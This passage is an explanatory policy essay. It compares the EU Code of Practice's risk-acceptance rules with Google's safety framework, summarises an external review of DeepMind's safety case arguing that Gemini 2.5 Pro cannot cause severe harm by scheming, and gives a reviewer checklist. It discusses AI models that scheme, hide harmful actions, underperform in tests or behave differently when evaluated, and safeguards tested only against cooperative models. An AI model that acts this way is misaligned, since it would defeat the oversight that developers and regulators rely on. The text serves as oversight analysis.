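Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They must then decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. The criteria must be measurable and form part of the company's framework, so the company should have them before it judges a particular model.

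The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) still lets a company base its criteria on capability levels, and optionally add propensities or risk estimates. Google can therefore present its CCLs and TCLs as part of its criteria without publishing a tolerable number of severe events. But it would have to explain how it uses those levels to decide whether risk is acceptable, and that explanation is weak because Google doesn't define "acceptable".

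Signatories must also apply a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail. For example, a company that could accept a miss rate of 1% might require 0.3% in its tests, in case a real model is better at hiding than the test models. The margin should also allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment. Google lists nearly the same considerations for ML R&D, but only as factors its assessment "could" take into account.

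The code treats a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, as sources of systemic risk. These propensities include misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. A signatory therefore can't assess a research model by its capabilities alone.

Like Google's framework, the code includes a principle of proportionality. A company should match its scrutiny, documentation and safeguards to the systemic risk, so a weaker model needs less work. But signatories recognise that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company can justify a shorter assessment of a harmless model, but it still has to set acceptance criteria.

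The code also seems stricter than Google's rule because its acceptance decision applies to further development. Google's deployment condition doesn't, and for development Google asks only whether the weights are secure.

The code is also stricter than Google about comparisons with other companies' models. It exempts a model from its security commitment only if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, whereas Google also allows comparisons with models that are not public.

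Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act, not the code of practice, and following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

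The code also requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The public may see only a summary. But the deadline suits products better than research models, because a signatory may start using a model internally months before the report is due.

In November 2026, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A monitor inside the laboratory could examine a decision about internal use as it is made, whereas a report due before a product launch might come only afterward.

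### An outside review of Google's 2025 safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues tested how much an outsider can learn from published documents. They examined Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months. Google's involvement was limited to clarifying the main claim before the project started and having a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Then they checked its scope, logic and evidence, did their own analysis of how the system could cause harm, and wrote three arguments against the case. They tried to show that the system was unsafe because people who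 write a safety case are likely to look harder for evidence that the system is safe.

The reviewers couldn't establish whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research. Google's model card cited the case, but the later version 3.0 of the framework described its entire approach to misalignment as exploratory. This is the most important gap for anyone trying to learn why Google accepted the risk, because the case doesn't explain the decision unless Google relied on it, however good the argument is.

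They also could not find out what Google meant by "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves, as roughly more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that can propose changes to Android or Google Search could do far more damage than one confined to a research team.

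The reviewers' strongest substantive objection is to Google's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do. The reviewers cite two accidents that nobody hid. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

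Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike incident meets their standard for a counterexample. Both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur would still have to get a harmful change past whoever checks it. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and still do enormous damage. A model with permission to make such changes might need much less stealth than Google assumed.

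Barrett and colleagues consider Google's test results moderate evidence that the model lacked robust stealth on the tasks Google designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth it would need in deployment. Google had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could in the tests, and the case didn't describe the oversight the model would face in deployment.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is too severe if Google intended the case only as research. They praised Google for publishing it and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. Google also drew their criticism partly because it published the case, since reviewers can't criticise a safety case that a company doesn't publish.

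They recommend that developers specify which decision a safety case supports, which version of the model it covers, and who will use the model, with what tools and oversight. A developer should also identify the weakest parts of its argument, quantify the doubts it accepts, and list the changes that would invalidate the case. Outside reviewers should be able to run tests themselves, or at least see representative logs, outputs from monitors, failures and near misses. If a company has to keep evidence secret, it should acknowledge that the evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible.

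Time is a practical obstacle. The review took the equivalent of one person working full time for about four months, and it covered only one round of criticism. Google announced two more Gemini 4 models within about two months of announcing Argon. But the six reviewers could have finished in under three weeks working full time. That would be a tolerable delay for a major model, especially if they could start before training finished.

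Google has begun to include more outside testing in its reports. Its Argon report has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but no such section for its assessment of the ML R&D and stealth thresholds. Outsiders may still have contributed to that assessment, but a reviewer should ask whether they did, since it covers the models that will help build Google's next ones.

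### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should answer these questions independently before reading the company's conclusion, as Barrett and colleagues did for several parts of their review. Some of the answers may be public. The reviewer will need a regulator's powers or access to the company's records to find the rest.

A bad sign is a reason to investigate further and doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. For example, a company might still judge the risk acceptable after its estimated rate of severe events rises from 0.001 to 0.003 a year. That is reasonable if it had already set a limit of 0.01, but suspicious if it chose the limit after seeing the new estimate.

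| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the company approve? | "Internal use", with no model version, list of tools or description of who will use it |
| Who made the decision, and who could have blocked it? | An unnamed committee, or a person whose main job is to launch the model |
| Where does severe harm begin? | The company drew the line after it saw the results |
| Which routes to harm did the company consider? | Only those for which it already had a test |
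| How often does the model misbehave? | A rate without the conditions, the number of runs or the uncertainty |
| Would the model behave the same way outside a test? | An average rate of evaluation awareness, with no separate figure for the most dangerous scenarios |
| Who tried to defeat the safeguards? | The company tested them only on cooperative models that made no attempt to hide anything |
| Does each piece of evidence count only once? | The company counts alignment training as a safeguard, then counts the resulting good behaviour as further protection |
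| How much risk remains, and what is the limit? | "Acceptable", "proportionate" or "better than the last model", with no further explanation |
| What is the weakest part of the argument? | The company can't name one, or lists open doubts without explaining why it accepts them |
| What would reverse the decision? | No trigger or review date, or an unchanged verdict after worse evidence and no explanation |
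| What did outside reviewers see? | A summary written by the team whose work they were supposed to check |
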